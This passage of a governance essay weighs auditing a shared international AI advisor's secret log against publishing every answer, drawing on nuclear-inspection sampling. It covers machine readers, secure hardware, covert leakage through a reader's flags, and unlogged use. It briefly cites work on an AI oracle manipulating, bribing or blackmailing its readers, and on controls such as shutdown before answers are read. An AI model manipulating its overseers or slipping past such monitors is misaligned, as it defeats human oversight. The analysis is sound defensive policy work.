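| 100 | 22,800 |
| 10 | 206,000 |
| 1 | 900,000 |

The formula closely approximates the exact sample size. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact sample was at most three items smaller in every case relevant to safeguards. For 100 violations in a million answers, it is about one answer smaller.

Sampling would work well against a member that often broke the rules. One full-time auditor, spending five minutes on each answer, could read 22,800 in about a year. But a member might need the advisor's help only once, for example to find an unknown flaw in the software that controls a neighbour's power grid. The auditor would have only a 2.3 per cent chance of reading that answer.

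Someone diverting plutonium usually has to tamper with several containers. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) explain in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* that the Agency's method also assumes the containers in a group hold equal amounts before anyone takes anything. Neither is true of the advisor's answers. Thousands might be translations and summaries worth almost nothing to a rival, while one might be worth more than all the rest.

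Auditors could concentrate on answers about dangerous subjects, but somebody would first have to sort the million answers by subject, and a member could disguise its question. Sampling also tends to miss answers that are suspicious only in combination. If a violation consists of two answers that each look harmless, a random sample of 22,800 will include both about one time in 1,900.

People could read the whole log. At an average of five minutes an answer, this would take about 50 auditors, far fewer than the Agency's 275 inspectors. But long technical answers take more than five minutes to read. If the average were an hour, the work would take nearly 600 auditors, and more as members asked more questions. Together, those auditors would know every secret in the log, so confidentiality is as strong a reason as cost to have machines read it.

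### Who vouches for the machine reader?

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving inspectors of AI companies read-only access to internal logs and letting them direct the company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search the logs for violations. For a shared advisor, an outside AI would be the better choice, because a fault that made the advisor give a harmful answer might also make it overlook that answer when checking its own log.

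Whatever reads the log must not become a new source of leaks. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes using an AI model as a trusted third party for private data. The model would keep no memory between tasks, and the system around it would strictly limit what information could leave. Auditors could have such a model read one of the advisor's answers and report any suspected violation without retaining the text.

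The members would also want proof that the agreed model had read the whole log. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a way to run a model inside secure hardware and produce tamper-resistant evidence that several parties can check. With this evidence, ten governments could confirm what had run without each sending an engineer to watch.

This moves some of the trust to the hardware. Baker and colleagues warn that a chip from an untrusted supplier could contain a hidden back door and suggest taking apart a random sample of chips to compare them with the published design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly warns that it may be difficult to verify that programs classifying an AI's output are running properly when someone is trying to defeat them.

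Even perfect hardware would not show that the reader has good judgement, so the audit staff could test the reader by mixing invented violations into the answers it checks. If the reader found all 300 invented violations, the staff could be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of violations like those. A real violator would try to think of something different, so the members could write the tests. Each member has a good reason to imagine what its rivals might try.

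The auditors would learn much less from themselves checking answers that the reader passed. If they checked 3,000 of those answers and found nothing wrong, then at the same level of confidence, as many as one in a thousand could still break a rule, which would mean about a thousand violations in the whole log.

The reader will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers, staff must review about 10,000 answers a year. At an hour each, the reviews would take six people. They would still see some secrets, but only a small part of the log.

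A member that did not trust the common reader might want to supply its own. Several readers from different countries would be less likely to miss the same problems, but each could be built to smuggle information out. A reader that marks each of a million answers as acceptable or suspicious produces a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, enough for about 20,000 words of text. Baker and colleagues point out that an output of even a few kilobytes could leak some of the data. A member's reader should therefore send its marks to the audit staff and never to the member.

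With these precautions, a government would have to trust the procedure for choosing the reader, testing it and inspecting the chips, rather than one auditor's word. Its own experts could take part in all three steps without seeing anyone's answers. Most states can play only a smaller part when the Agency draws a conclusion.

### Use outside the log

An unlogged question corresponds to undeclared nuclear activity, and auditors cannot find it by sampling the log.

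The auditors can limit cheating by accounting for the advisor's computing power. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains in its verification report that computing power is finite, so the more of it inspectors can match to permitted work, the less remains for anything else. The auditors could compare the computers' electricity use with what the logged answers should have required.

This has the same weakness as the material balance at a reprocessing plant. If the measurements were accurate to 1 per cent, an operator could produce about 10,000 unlogged answers of average length within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that small-scale use could go undetected within such margins. They also doubt that whistleblowers or interviews would reliably reveal it, because so few people would need to know about it.

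They are more hopeful about monitoring inside the chips or on the connections between them. Such devices might let inspectors establish that a model had stayed on approved computers and that they knew about all its uses. Much of this technology was still unbuilt or untested when they wrote in 2025.

A copied model would be harder to find, because a member that stole the advisor could run it on its own computers without drawing power from the shared ones. Splitting the encrypted model among the members, as Forethought suggests, would make it difficult to steal while it was locked, but the operators must unlock it to use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it extremely difficult to show convincingly that nobody has copied a set of data.

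Auditors would therefore need evidence from outside the log. Krawec recommends checking the parties' declarations against inspections and open sources, as the Agency does. Employees might also report unlogged use if they could do so safely. Baker and colleagues suggest sending employees on routine visits to an office the inspectors control, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. But the audit staff could normally say only that they had looked for unlogged use and found no sign of it.

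### The argument for replacing publication

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. For the shared advisor, the case for using the log instead of publishing every answer depends on five premises. The argument is newly constructed here, and the works named in it support only parts of it:

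1. Publishing every answer would cause serious harm.
2. Auditors with the full log could find enough violations to deter the members.
3. The auditors could keep the answers secret.
4. The members would accept the auditors' conclusions without reading the log.
5. The members could share the benefits and cope with violations without publishing everything.

Publishing an answer about the weak points of a power grid would clearly do harm. Publishing a prediction can also do harm. According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), a forecast of a share price may become wrong because traders act on it, and a respected system's forecast that a company will go bankrupt may cause the bankruptcy. A finance ministry could not safely ask whether one of the country's banks was about to fail if the advisor's answers were public.

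Even if few answers are this sensitive, as a supporter of publication could argue, somebody would have to identify and withhold them before the rest were released, and no one can take back a published answer. If 100 answers a year were dangerous and the sorting caught 95 per cent of them, five would reach the public. If a machine reader missed the same share in a secret log, five dangerous answers would escape review, but they would not spread beyond the members that had asked for them. This difference is a good reason to be careful with doubtful answers, but it does not justify keeping a vaccine method secret.

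Auditors could deter violations only if they read everything. A member that needed one forbidden answer would probably risk a 2.3 per cent chance of detection, but not a 95 per cent chance. The best objection to an auditor-only log is that an auditor may lack the knowledge to recognise the harm. A question about the pressure in a certain pipeline may look routine to everyone except the engineers of the country that owns it. If the log were published, those engineers could read the question and raise the alarm.

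The members could give the machine reader confidential lists of the plants, networks and people they most wanted to protect, so that it could flag questions that matched a list. That would give the reader some of the victim's knowledge, but each list would also be a set of targets, and no government would include a weakness it hadn't noticed.

Keeping the answers secret is harder than guarding plutonium, because an auditor who understands an answer can remember it after leaving. An inspector can measure a container of plutonium without taking any, and a radiation detector at the gate might catch a thief. The log would also attract spies, since it would hold the plans and worries of ten governments. Iranian officials had the Agency's confidential papers for about eighteen years before the public learned of it, and the auditors might be equally slow to notice a theft.

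Having an AI read the log is the best protection against leaks, because the operators can wipe its memory after each task. For human auditors, Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much they see, or physically isolating those who volunteer for the work. They also list safer ways to store data, such as keeping it in the owner's country or deleting it after a short time. Early deletion would limit what a spy could steal, but it would prevent auditors from connecting questions a member spread over several years. These measures would not make a leak impossible, but they could reduce the number of people who know a particular answer from several hundred to perhaps two or three.

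The members might accept a clean report without seeing the evidence, as governments usually do with the Agency's conclusions, but an accusation would be harder to accept on trust. If the auditors reported that one member had used the advisor to look for weaknesses in another's grid, the accused would deny it, the victim would want to see what the advisor had answered, and the other eight would have to decide whom to believe. A finding of violation would therefore force disclosure, so the log would protect a member's privacy only until someone made a serious case against that member.

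The members could at least disclose the evidence in stages. Baker and colleagues describe a sequence for ambiguous findings: first a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of the computers. For the advisor, a small panel from uninvolved members could read the disputed entry first. The panel could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had edited the entry, and a replay to confirm that the advisor gave that answer. It would then have much firmer evidence than senators had about the sampling at Parchin.

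The evidence might also come from a member's spies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls this the disclosure dilemma, because revealing what a government knows can also reveal how it found out. The member could tell the auditors which part of the log to examine without explaining why. But if any accusation were enough to give a government access to a rival's entries, governments would make accusations to read them. The auditors should therefore decide when the evidence justifies wider disclosure.

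The last premise is the weakest, because an auditor-only log does nothing to share the benefit of an answer. Equal access helps, since a member could ask for a vaccine method that another had already obtained, but it would have to think of asking. Countries outside the partnership could not ask at all. The auditors could publish a list of subjects, but an entry such as "new vaccine for a cattle disease" might reveal an outbreak.

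A separate rule could deal with part of this by requiring the member that asked to release medical and scientific methods within, say, two years, unless the auditors agreed that release would be dangerous. The delay would give the member a reason to pay for the experts and experiments needed to turn an answer into a product. But it would also let the member withhold a lifesaving method during an epidemic, so the rule would need an exception for emergencies.

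Auditors can't stop a member from withdrawing and using what it has learned against the others. Members of a shared advisor would probably insist on a right to leave, like the one parties to the NPT have. The others could cut off a departing member's access, and Forethought's switches would let them shut down the computers if it tried to seize the advisor, but they could not take back what it had learned. A treaty could say that the ban on harming other members continued after withdrawal, but that clause would hardly stop a government that planned to attack. When the members decide what the advisor may answer, they should assume that a departing member will keep every answer it has received.

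### The argument for publishing every answer

Auditors try to catch a member that uses the advisor to gain a secret advantage, while publication removes the advantage. If a member asks for a new weapon design, its rivals can read the design the same day and start preparing a defence. A member that withdraws has no answers that the others lack. Members also do not have to trust an audit staff, and there is no secret log to steal.

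This works best when knowledge helps everyone about equally. It fails when attack is much easier than defence. For example, publishing a flaw in widely used software would help every attacker before all users could fix it. It also favours countries that can act quickly. Ten governments might read the same design for a cheaper chip, but only one or two would have the factories to make it.

Publication would also let more people notice if the advisor itself behaved badly. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that an AI confined to answering questions can still affect the world through its answers, for example by manipulating, bribing or blackmailing the people who read them. Economists in ten countries might notice that the advisor's tax advice always favoured one member. A small audit staff could miss this, particularly if its machine reader had the same bias.

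But a manipulative answer would reach many more people if the members published it. The paper suggests two protections. In one, the operators shut the AI down before anyone reads its answer, which removes its motive to manipulate the readers. In the other, the AI can choose only from a short list of answers believed to be safe. A list could work for selecting the safest of four bridge designs, but hardly for inventing a vaccine. An advisor limited to a list would also produce fewer secrets, so the choice between a log and publication would matter less.

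Neither a public archive nor a secret log solves the problem of unlogged use. Either can omit an answer, and the public would know only about the answers it received. Publication would therefore still require inspections of the computers, but it would avoid most of the difficulty of persuading people to trust a secret reading of the log.

The most serious practical objection is that members would stop asking sensitive questions. A government that wanted to protect its grid would consult a national AI instead, and neither auditors nor the public could see the exchange. The published record might look reassuring because the dangerous work had moved elsewhere. Forethought's draft treaty would restrict the training of very powerful models outside the project, but members could still use weaker ones.

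Supporters could answer that a shared advisor should not do secret work for governments. It could focus on medicine, energy and basic science, where members gain from each other's questions. That is reasonable if members have other ways to protect their grids, but it would be much less acceptable to a small country that joined because it had no powerful AI of its own.

Publishing after a delay would preserve some of the benefits. A six-month delay would allow time to repair a software flaw and would make most market forecasts harmless. But six months might also be long enough for a member to use a military advantage, so auditors would still have to read the answers during the delay. The delay could vary by subject. Because members could not recall a published answer, a delay that was too long would be easier to correct than one that was too short.
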